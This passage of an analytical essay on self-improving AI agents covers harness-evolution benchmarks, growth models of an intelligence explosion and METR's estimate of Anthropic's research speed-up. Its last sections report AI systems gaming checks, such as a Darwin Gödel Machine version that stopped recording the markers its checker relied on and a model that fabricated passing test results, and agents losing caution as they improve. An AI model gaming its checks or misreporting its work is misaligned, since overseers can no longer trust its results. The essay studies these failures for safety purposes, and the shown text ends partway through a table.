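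rounded to a whole number. In the office-work experiment the limit started at three, fell to two halfway through and ended at one. Bundles of edits are useful early on, when several changes may have to work together, but single edits make it easier to see what helped.

To decide how large a score gain had to be, the researchers first measured how much the unchanged agent's results varied. On a coding benchmark with 178 attempts, two tests of the same agent could differ by three solved attempts, so a gain of that size counted as noise. In the first round, two proposals added a reminder to check the work before finishing. The method kept the one that gained seven solved attempts, even though it more than doubled the cost, and rejected the one that gained three at 26% extra cost.

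Xia and colleagues ran the process separately for coding, office work and engineering design, with a frozen Claude Opus 4.8 as the agent's model. They then tested the final harnesses on benchmarks not used in the search. For office work, they used 120 legal tasks in the search and compared the result with four earlier methods that had the same starting point and number of candidates. "Other benchmarks" in the table is the average of three tests covering a wider range of professional work.

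| Harness | Legal tasks used in the search | Held-out legal tasks | Other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 |
| Meta-Harness | 93.0 | 89.2 | 40.6 |
| HarnessX | 91.8 | 89.1 | 39.7 |
| TTHE | 91.1 | 88.5 | 38.0 |
| AHE | 90.7 | 88.7 | 39.2 |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 |

RRSI improved the agent the least on the tasks used in the search, but by far the most on the other benchmarks. Two of the earlier methods made the agent worse on those other benchmarks than it was at the start.

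The middle column is the most worrying. All the methods improved on the held-out legal tasks, and Meta-Harness tied with RRSI, so a held-out test of the same kind of work would not have revealed the problem. Such a test can show that an agent has overfitted to particular tasks, but not that it has overfitted to legal work or to the benchmark's marking.

The final harnesses show what went wrong. Meta-Harness had added a 730-word working method that began by telling the agent it would be graded against a strict item-by-item rubric. TTHE had built up about 8,500 words of instructions, including about 1,000 that applied only to marked-up documents. Neither had copied any answers. RRSI accepted only four of 32 candidate edits. Those four mostly made the agent reread its finished files and list what was missing, which is useful in almost any office job.

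When the researchers removed the limits on both proposals and acceptance, the score on the search tasks rose to 92.8 and the average on the other benchmarks fell to 40.3. A second full run averaged 43.7 on those benchmarks, so the result was not due to chance in a single run.

Results in the other two fields were less clear. In coding, the agent gained 6.0 points on the benchmark used in the search but only 1.8 on another, where it already scored 82.0. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the model, the gains were 14.1 and 2.2. In engineering design, the gains were 4.9 and 4.3, though the uncertainty range for the second is about 1 to 12 points. Simulators marked the engineering tasks, so that gain can't come from learning to score well with an AI judge.

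This is good evidence that a self-improving agent can learn habits that work outside its training tasks. AIDE²'s gains on other benchmarks and the transfer of the hyperagents' improvers also support this. But Xia and colleagues' harnesses were each tested only in their own field, so the legal harness, for example, was never tried on engineering. The office agent also used 55% more tokens per attempt than at the start, so some of its gain came from extra computing. And people designed the rules that guarded the search against misleading scores, whereas an unguided agent would have to discover for itself that it should distrust its own scores.

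### Is there such a thing as a general method?

A more theoretical objection is that no method can be good at everything. In the 1990s, David Wolpert and William Macready proved a family of results known as the "no free lunch" theorems. One of them concerns search. Let $f$ be a function whose best value an algorithm is looking for, and let $d_m$ be the series of values it finds in $m$ different tries. For any two algorithms $a_1$ and $a_2$,

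$$\sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a_2)$$

where the sum covers every possible function. Averaged over all of them, a brilliant search algorithm does no better than a random one.

The same is true of learning. For example, one program is given the first three bits of a four-bit string and predicts that the fourth will repeat the third, while another predicts that it will differ. Each program is right for eight of the 16 possible strings. So is any other rule, because each three-bit beginning is followed by 0 in one string and by 1 in another.

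François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI tests, used these theorems in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that if no method works well on every problem, then every intelligence is specialised for some range of problems, and human intelligence is specialised for human life. A human brain in an octopus's body would probably not survive for long. Much of what people can do also depends on things outside their brains, such as language, tools, books and other people. An agent that improved only its own "brain" would therefore soon be limited by its surroundings.

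The no-free-lunch theorems are correct, but they average over all possible problems, and nearly all of those are noise. Of all strings of a thousand bits, fewer than one in a million can be compressed by more than 20 bits. The real world is far more regular. Objects stay where people put them, nearby things affect each other more than distant ones do, and the same physical laws hold everywhere. A method that looks for simple, repeated patterns will therefore do well on almost anything a person would want to know, even though it does badly on random strings. The theorems also apply to people, who are the standard for AGI, so they can't show that a machine is unable to match people.

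Chollet's point about surroundings is harder to answer. An agent that improves itself by solving legal tasks will adapt to legal tasks, as the earlier methods did in Xia and colleagues' experiment. One partial reply is that language models' training text includes much of the culture that Chollet says intelligence depends on. But learning about a setting from text is different from working in it. If an agent works only with a code editor and a test suite, there is little reason to expect it to become good at things it never encounters there.

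### How broad are the best models?

Chollet's later work suggests measuring generality by how efficiently a system learns new skills, without listing the skills it should have. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* accordingly reserves the term AGI for a system that can learn whatever people can, as efficiently as they do. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games with no instructions. The player must explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and reach it in few moves. People can solve all the games. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), leading models scored under 1% when the test came out in March 2026.

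By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on an adapted one. The standard setup carries forward only the notes the model writes, while the adapted one also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. On 96% of levels, the model needed fewer actions than the median person. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on the adapted one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

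The gap between the two setups comes mostly from memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On one game, no leading model got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol solved all six once it could keep its reasoning. A self-improving agent could plausibly find a fix like this. The agent in Frieder's *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026) reached 75.56% on the public leaderboard with an open model running offline on a single graphics processor. It keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts, and its weights don't train on the test games.

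These scores are hard to reconcile with the view that models can only repeat what they have practised, although the models may have practised similar games. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 warn that developers can overfit even a carefully built test by training on data aimed at it, although this is harder with interactive games. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model impressive but denies that the result proves AGI, and expects it to struggle with open-ended real-world work. The games leave out much of what such work involves. They are short, the state of the board is always visible, and the program signals when the player has finished a level.

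*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark, tests breadth with 544 questions that most people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, so the test can measure whether a model succeeds reliably rather than occasionally.

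The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. Some of this drop is expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with perception than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 questions about images, also found consistent weaknesses on visual tasks that people find easy. Kelly and colleagues built their questions from ones that at least one model had already got wrong, so everyday error rates should be lower. But people pass such tests without effort, and AGI as defined here covers nearly all cognitive work, so a weakness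 in something as basic as counting mugs matters.

Visual perception is hard for current models, but that may not last, because it is easy to score. When a graphics program draws a table with seven mugs, four of them steaming, the correct answers to any questions about the mugs are already known. The program can produce millions of such pictures, and an agent could train on them without anyone labelling them. A self-improving agent should find it easier to fix weaknesses of this kind than those where the right answer is hard to determine.

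### Abilities that are hard to score

An agent can get a score on a coding task in minutes, but a company or a research programme may take years to succeed or fail, and then it is hard to tell which of many decisions determined the outcome. Small errors can also add up more over a long project, although a good agent would notice and correct many of them.

An agent could run a thousand copies of itself in parallel for three months to get a thousand project outcomes, but at $10,000 per copy this would cost $10 million. It would be cheaper to learn to predict outcomes from early signs. Public code archives record thousands of software projects from the first line to success or abandonment. The agent could read the first six months of each project, predict how it ended and check the prediction against the record. Once its predictions were good, it could use them to score its own decisions after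 a week instead of a year. However, it might then select for projects that look promising early, which is another form of overfitting and would take much longer to discover.

AGI as defined here doesn't require physical skill, but an agent without it would depend on others to run its experiments. Dong and colleagues find that interaction in software has advanced much faster than interaction in the physical world. One reason is that a program can't reset the real world. If a robot practising with a teapot spills the tea, something has to clean it up before the next attempt. A simulated kitchen resets instantly, and a thousand copies of it can run at once.

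In 2026, researchers reported that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5 could send low-level commands directly to robots, although they remained weaker at handling objects than at other tasks. It isn't known whether the models were trained on robot data. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 75 on a preview of a new robotics test.

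Dong and colleagues propose that an agent should practise in simulation until it can cope with the real world, then use its experience there to make the simulation more realistic, and continue practising in both. An agent could follow this plan without human guidance, since it could correct the simulation using real-world results. Progress would be slow wherever the simulation is poor, because a robot trained in a simulated kitchen with the wrong friction will learn to rely on that error.

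Negotiating, teaching and managing require judgement about people. These tasks have no answer key, and the obvious ways to score them are poor. A student's rating of a lesson, for example, partly measures how much she enjoyed it. Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often fails to grasp what its user wanted, and that it is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. This is one reviewer's impression, but it is what one would expect from a model trained mostly against automatic scores.

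Copies of an agent could negotiate with each other, but they might only learn to deal with copies of themselves, so an agent has to deal with people to learn about them. This needn't count as human guidance, because a shopkeeper who haggles with the agent is part of its surroundings, like a chess opponent, and doesn't choose its goals or methods. The agent could predict what the shopkeeper will accept, make an offer and learn from the reply. It can check predictions about a single conversation at once, but it has to wait a year to see whether an employee it manages is better at her job by then. An agent choosing a successor for its skill as a manager would have to wait just as long.

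## Does each round of improvement make the next one easier?

Slow feedback is one reason a self-improving agent might improve more slowly over time. Another is that easy improvements tend to come first, so later ones take more work. But each improved agent is also a better researcher than the last. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on which effect grows faster, and economists have a simple equation for comparing them.

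### The growth equation

Let $A$ be software efficiency, meaning how much useful work an AI system does with a given amount of computing power (or "compute"). Let $R$ be research input, the effort that goes into raising $A$. The standard growth model is

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

The left side is the proportional growth rate of $A$, and $c$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much extra effort speeds up growth. It is usually below 1, because two teams working at once will sometimes try the same idea. If $\lambda$ is 0.6, doubling the effort makes growth about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as $A$ rises. If $\beta$ is 0.5, the growth rate from the same effort falls by about 29% each time $A$ doubles.

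When people do the research, $R$ grows only as fast as companies can hire. When AI does it, software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so $R$ grows in proportion to $A$. The growth rate is then proportional to

$$A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

Each doubling takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long as the last, so growth speeds up if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$ and slows down if it is smaller. The table shows two cases in which the first doubling takes six months and $\lambda$ is 0.6.

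| | $\beta$ = 0.5 | $\beta$ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling, compared with the last | 0.93 times | 1.11 times |
| Tenth doubling | 3.2 months | 15.3 months |
| First ten doublings together | 45 months | 100 months |
| All later doublings included | about 90 months | no limit |

In the first case, the equation gives infinitely many doublings in about seven and a half years. That can't happen, so the equation must fail at some point, presumably when the software nears the best the hardware allows.

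In the second case, growth slows but never stops, and efficiency still rises a thousandfold in a little over eight years. An intelligence explosion requires $\lambda$ to exceed $\beta$, but reaching AGI requires only a finite amount of improvement. Self-improving agents could therefore do so even if every round were harder than the last. They would stall completely only if something the equation leaves out stopped them, such as a ceiling on what their methods can achieve.

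### The argument over diminishing returns

The philosopher David Chalmers gave a careful version of Good's argument in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). It depends on his "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, intelligence grows exponentially. If a 10% gain instead led to a 5% gain, then 2.5% and so on, intelligence would level off about 21% above where it started.

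Chalmers thinks the gains from each round are more likely to grow than to shrink, because small differences in design ability seem to make large differences to the results. He gives the example of Turing, who helped invent the computer even though his brain was not very different from those of most people, who invent nothing important.

David Thorstad, another philosopher, argues the opposite in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). Thorstad cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that ideas have become harder to find in many fields. The chip industry needed about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years. Thorstad also points out that exponential growth in hardware has often produced only linear gains in performance, for instance in chess.

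The Turing example gives little support to the proportionality thesis. It shows that able people achieve more, but not that the tenth generation of designers would find it as easy to improve on the ninth as the second did to improve on the first.

However, the chip example is weaker evidence against accelerating self-improvement than it may seem. The number of researchers grew 18-fold, or about four doublings, while chip density doubled about twenty times. If chips had done their own research, and each doubling of density had doubled the number of researchers, research effort would have doubled about twenty times instead of the four that were needed, and progress would have sped up enormously. Sceptics therefore have to show that the difficulty of finding ideas grows faster than the supply of researchers.

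Thorstad's point about performance is harder to answer. Efficient software lets an agent run a thousand copies of itself, but a thousand mediocre researchers may never have the idea that one good researcher would. This applies especially to agents that are still worse than people at important parts of research.

Growth speeds up if the ratio $\lambda/\beta$ is above 1, but attempts to measure the parameters haven't settled whether it is. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a central estimate of about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The two cases in the table, with ratios of 1.2 and 0.8, are both well within that range. Estimates based on the history of single fields also disagree, with chess programs somewhat below 1 and computer vision above it. The ratio is hard to measure partly because researchers, chips and efficiency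 have all grown together, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed.

### Letting the improved agent do the improving

An experiment could avoid some of these difficulties by putting an improved agent in charge of the next improvements and checking whether it does the job better. Srikanth and colleagues did this in their "ignition test" of AIDE², and the evolved agent ran the loop about as well as Weco's human-engineered one.

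The evolved agent did keep finding improvements that the loop accepted. Srikanth and colleagues say they can't tell which of the two agents is better, because noise builds up across both loops and further runs would cost too much. The comparison is also demanding because Weco's agent was already better than the simple agent from which the evolved one descended. Putting that simple agent in charge as well would be a more useful test of whether improvement compounds, since the evolved agent might beat its own ancestor while only matching Weco's.

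Experiments on smaller agents, including the one in which the hyperagents' head start faded, have also not shown compounding over long runs. Even where self-improvement works, the gains may not justify the computation. *The RSI Tax* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) measured that computation by counting every token an agent uses to improve itself, including those used on changes it later rejects.

They gave agents a series of tasks and recorded the score on each task before the agent could learn from it. The series included 105 software tasks, in seven chains of related work, and 89 varied command-line tasks. Two language models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Luna, attempted both sets with each of six methods. One method never learned anything. The simplest of the others kept a single note of at most 2,048 tokens. After every four tasks, the model revised the note based on its recent failures, without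 testing whether the revision helped.

ReasoningBank stores lessons from past tasks and retrieves those that seem relevant. EvoSkill writes and tests reusable skill files. Meta-Harness and RRSI rewrite the harness, as in Xia and colleagues' experiments. The scores below are averages over the two models and two sets of tasks. The token totals include tokens used both to do the tasks and to learn from them.

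| Method | Average score | Total tokens (billions) | Share of learning cost spent on testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 54.5% | 0.93 | – |
| One short note | 59.2% | 0.95 | none |
| ReasoningBank | 53.6% | 1.00 | none |
| Meta-Harness | 57.1% | 2.55 | 75% |
| EvoSkill | 55.4% | 3.04 | 78% |
| RRSI | 54.9% | 2.73 | 94% |

The note did at least as well as the three token-intensive methods in every setting. Its lead in accuracy may be luck, since it succeeded in 225 of the 388 attempts and Meta-Harness succeeded in 217. But it also used 66% to 71% fewer tokens on average, a difference much too large to be luck.

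The methods that used the most tokens used them mostly to test each candidate change by rerunning old tasks. In one setting, EvoSkill used 497 million tokens to retest skills it already had, compared with 182 million to do all 89 new tasks. The methods other than the note used between 24% and 64% of their learning tokens on changes that no later task used.

The comparison is a little unfair to these methods, because they had only two or four recent tasks on which to test each change. RRSI had 120 legal tasks in Xia and colleagues' experiment, and four tasks are hardly enough to distinguish a good change from a lucky one. The series were also short. On the command-line tasks with DeepSeek, the agent used about 340,000 fewer tokens per task with Meta-Harness than with the note. But the improvement process had used 578 million tokens, so saving that many would have taken about 1,700 tasks, even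 if the process had stopped there. A company could easily recover those tokens over millions of tasks, but not if the agent rewrote itself after every few.

The high cost of testing also limits how much a better improver can speed up the next round. If 94% of the cost of a round is testing, an agent that proposed changes for free would save only 6%. To save more, it would have to propose better changes, so that fewer needed testing.

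### What METR found at Anthropic

Company data are messier than these experiments, but they concern the strongest models. The most detailed evidence so far is METR's assessment of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR worked on it for 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal records on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

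The public part of METR's analysis relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025. It included models that Anthropic never released, and dated these from the day most employees could use them. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR worked from records of the unreleased models and didn't ask to try them itself.

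| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from other developers | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement, including unpublished evidence | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The range in the second row is wide because the index has no natural unit. The main alternatives make different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and Brinsa reports that METR found most of them fitted the data about equally well. Not everyone on the team agreed with the overall judgement, which covers only well-specified tasks.

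METR thinks AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, though it stresses that this estimate is subjective. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it thinks factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, but now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

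Readers can check little of this. METR published a table of what it saw but could not describe, which according to Bot Mutiny includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Readers would need both to estimate $\lambda$ and $\beta$. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details could show competitors how to go faster. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion.

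There is some reason to think the redactions don't hide a much smaller speed-up. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that document. The finding surprised some well-informed people. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

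### Other explanations for the speed-up

A similar jump happened once before. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which they train by reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. Coding agents were not yet good enough to have caused that speedup.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist points out that the earlier speed-up was mostly OpenAI's, and that Anthropic's models showed none until late 2025. Each company therefore sped up once, by about a factor of two, and Anthropic may just have benefited from reasoning models later. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) finds that the scores also fit a one-off jump when Anthropic built its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate.

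After a one-off gain, scores should follow a new, steeper line. If each model speeds up work on the next, scores should instead follow a curve that keeps getting steeper. A year of noisy scores is not enough to tell the two apart, and only the curve would suggest that $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$.

It also matters how much of research AI actually accelerates. Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code as they used to, but suppose that coding takes up half of a researcher's time and that the other half is no faster. In the simplest economic model, known as Cobb–Douglas, the researcher's output rises by

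$$8^{0.5} \approx 2.8$$

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Greenblatt has suggested that software progress is proportional to

$$\text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{compute}^{0.45}$$

With the same compute, making labour 2.8 times as productive would then make progress about 1.8 times as fast, or about 1.5 times as fast if half of the code is padding. So an eightfold increase in code is compatible with METR's estimate, but it would probably not double the pace of progress by itself.

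*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses the same formula to challenge METR's figure of 80%. If AI makes researchers more productive, they will have more ideas to test, so the company has a good reason to give them more compute. If labour and compute both double, progress also doubles, with 55% of the gain due to labour and 45% to compute. Dividing METR's 80% in the same proportions attributes about 44% of the speed-up to AI and 36% to compute. METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but training compute is different from the compute that researchers use for experiments.

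Anthropic certainly has more chips. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But compute was already growing steadily under the old trend, so it can explain a faster pace only if that growth sped up or researchers got a larger share. Tadepalli's split also assumes that Anthropic could expand research compute as fast as it wanted. If chips were scarce, AI accounts for more of the speedup than the split suggests.

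It's fair to say that AI caused the extra compute when explaining why Anthropic sped up, because there would have been no point in buying it without the extra ideas. But the distinction between ideas and compute matters a lot for whether agents could keep improving by themselves, since better software doesn't produce more chips.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models trained since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of its own code. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly a base model predicts text. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February, seven times as fast.

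Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between when it predicts the next one. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity used to fall by about 2% a year and now falls by about 14%. Under the usual scaling laws, each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the last, so we would have expected progress to slow down.

This, too, has a plausible explanation that doesn't involve AI doing the research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem in early 2026 and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once, using chips it had already accumulated. A company president described the first model of this period similarly. On this view, the flat line before 2026 was the anomaly, and the steep part should flatten once OpenAI has caught up.

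The data fit this account fairly well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart. The measurements may also be unreliable, because OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens during this period and admits that the held-out sample was small. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact, although Mowshowitz doubts it.

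Pretraining loss also misses a lot, since GPT-5.2 was far more capable than GPT-4 but had a similar loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which is where models learn much of their skill at science and coding. Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied to OpenAI's loss curve by publishing Anthropic's, which also falls over time.

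OpenAI's loss departed from its trend, while broad indices of capability stayed on theirs. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a hypothesis from METR's researchers that this happened because models differ in how much they gain from producing more output. If so, a base model could improve quickly without a matching rise in its benchmark scores.

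### Chips, time and the next doubling

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) assumes METR's estimate is correct and works out what it implies. Cotra works at METR but was not part of the assessment. Progress comes from better software and more training compute. If the pace of overall progress doubled without compute growing any faster, software progress must have sped up by more than that, perhaps two to three times. Cotra assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter equally, so labour must have increased by the square of this, about four to nine times. Ideas also run out sooner when progress is faster, which raises the figure to around ten times.

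This means each researcher would get about ten days of work done every day. Anthropic's staff estimated a similar speed-up for themselves in informal polls in October, about 12 times on average, though METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. Cotra writes that if the acceleration leads to further acceleration, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Cotra's arithmetic can also support a more cautious conclusion, since ten times the labour has produced only twice the progress. On the same assumptions, doubling the pace of software progress again would take four times as much labour, or 40 times the original amount, and the next doubling would take 160 times. Both numbers would be higher if new ideas became harder to find. AI might supply increases like these, since Anthropic staff estimated their gain in output at only about four times in March. But the two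 surveys asked different questions, and people are poor judges of their own productivity.

Ege Erdil, a researcher who has long argued that compute limits what extra research labour can achieve, expects full automation to take much longer. How much limited compute slows progress depends on how well extra labour can replace it. In Greenblatt's formula, labour can partly replace compute, because researchers with few chips can think harder about which experiments to run. If labour can't replace compute at all, ten times the labour adds nothing once every chip is busy.

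Suppose that Greenblatt's formula gives the research input in the growth equation and that the number of chips is fixed. When AI does the research, labour grows in proportion to $A$, but input grows only in proportion to $A^{0.55}$. Growth then speeds up only if

$$0.55\,\lambda > \beta$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.6, the left side is 0.33. Each doubling now takes about 1.13 times as long as the last when $\beta$ is 0.5, a value that led to an explosion in the first table. The same ideas and agents can produce either outcome, depending on whether the supply of chips for experiments keeps up.

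Time is a separate limit, because some experiments can't be sped up. If designing a model takes ten days and training it takes 90, an agent that designs ten times as fast shortens the cycle from 100 days to 91. More chips would shorten the training, but only up to a point, because many steps in a large training run must happen in order. Agents can save more time on small experiments, which finish in an hour and run in parallel, if the results carry over to large models.

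There are ways around both limits. More efficient training methods reduce the compute each experiment needs, and better judgement means fewer wasted experiments. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. This is evidence against an imminent stall, but Anthropic can keep buying chips, so we can't infer what would happen if it couldn't.

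Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures come from guided research, in which people hire the staff, choose the projects and decide who gets the chips. An agent working without this guidance would probably begin with much less research input. Suppose it could do a tenth as much useful research as the company. With $\lambda$ at 0.6, progress would take about four times as long, so the first doubling would take two years instead of six months. Even with $\beta$ at 0.5 and enough chips for growth to keep speeding up, the explosion that took 90 months in the first table would take about 30 years.

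## What are the dangers if no person checks the changes?

People in AI research supply ideas and make decisions, but they also notice when a change is bad in a way that no score measures. Without them, the process loses this check and could do harm long before it reaches general intelligence.

### From a bad change to a catastrophe

Suppose a coding agent rewrites its own harness, and its score depends on how few errors appear in its logs.

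1. One version stops logging a certain kind of error. Its code is as faulty as before, but its score goes up, so the selection rule keeps it.
2. Its descendants inherit the change.
3. Later versions read the logs to decide what to fix. They never see the missing errors, so they build new features on top of the faulty code.
4. The agent makes changes faster than people can read them. By the time someone finds the problem, hundreds of later changes depend on it.

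A flaw can spread this way even if it gives only a modest advantage. Suppose 5% of an agent's versions cheat, and in each round a cheating version leaves 1.5 times as many descendants as an honest one. After ten rounds, the odds that a version cheats are

$$\frac{0.05}{0.95} \times 1.5^{10} \approx 3$$

or three to one, so about 75% of versions now cheat. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure pressures of this kind in reinforcement learning, where the aim is to find out which parts of the training make a bad trait more common.

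Selecting agents by their scores removes many bad changes, since most faults make an agent worse at its tasks. The faults that remain either raise the score or don't affect it. Loss of caution is a likely example, because an ordinary coding benchmark has no tasks where the right response is to refuse.

The four steps produce a faulty agent, but to cause a catastrophe, the agent would also have to be very capable and have access to something important, such as a power grid or a bank's computers. The fault would also have to stay hidden until it had both.

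The fourth step describes where AI companies are heading better than it describes today's experiments. AIDE² accepted seven rewrites in eight days, and one person could easily have read them all. But Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code per day as they did in 2024, and they presumably can't read code that much faster.

### Three kinds of harm

In the example above, the agent's goals drift. It ends up pursuing something its builders didn't want, although nobody intended this and no single change looked dramatic.

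Another danger is that an agent might gain an ability nobody has tested for, such as breaking into computer systems, while still doing what people ask. Cheng (2026) reports in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, but nobody knew this when the model came out because the test didn't exist yet. Changes to the harness make such surprises more likely, because a safety test of a model in a basic harness can miss what it could do in one like AIDE²'s.

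In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the skills models need for AI research, which matter most here, are also getting harder to measure. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests of these skills have saturated, meaning models score too near the top for the tests to tell them apart.

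Finally, people who use few safeguards may build capable systems. The agent could do exactly what its owner wants, and the owner might be criminal or careless.

Having a person review every change would help most with preventing drift. It would be less effective at catching new abilities, because a dozen edits that each look harmless can together produce one. It would not stop an owner who reviews harmful changes and approves them.

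### The Darwin Gödel Machine's faked tests

The best-known case of a self-improving agent cheating involves two separate faults. The first was in the base model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its prompts got very long, it sometimes wrote text that looked like a tool's output instead of running the tool. In one log, it reported that six tests had all passed in 0.001 seconds and said this speed was expected, although it had not run any tests. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a hallucination, and nothing suggests that the model meant to deceive anyone. But an agent that relied on such reports to judge its own changes could keep untested code.

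The researchers then had the Darwin Gödel Machine try to fix this habit. They scored each version from 0 to 2 on three programming tasks. A version earned up to one point for avoiding fake tool output and, once it managed that, up to one more for using tools whenever it called the model. To catch fakes, the software added special markers to the record of each real tool use. If the markers appeared in the model's ordinary text, the model was imitating a tool. The researchers hid the checking code from the agents and told them not to change the markers.

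Version 96, which emerged during 150 rounds of changes, scored 1.67 by making real progress on stopping the model from making up tool results. Its lineage included attempts such as deleting tool output when no tool had run. Version 114 reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications because it had stopped recording the markers the checker relied on. The checker found nothing wrong, though the model could still make up results.

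This closely matches the log example. A rule that kept the highest scorer would have selected the cheat over the honest repair. Zhang and colleagues saw more cheating when agents could read the checking code, so hiding it helped, but it didn't prevent the problem. People caught this case, which was about as easy to catch as such cheating can be because it involved only three tasks and a two-step lineage.

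### Agents that become less safe as they improve

In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao, Ren and colleagues coined "misevolution" for self-improvement that goes wrong in ways nobody intended. They studied agents that change their weights, memory, tools or workflow (the sequence of steps in which an agent calls its model).

In one experiment, a coding agent worked on SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and wrote down the strategies it had learned. In another, an automatic search spent 20 rounds improving a workflow for short programming problems. The researchers then asked both agents to write malicious code and tested whether a short reminder would restore their caution.

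| | Before | After self-improvement | With a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
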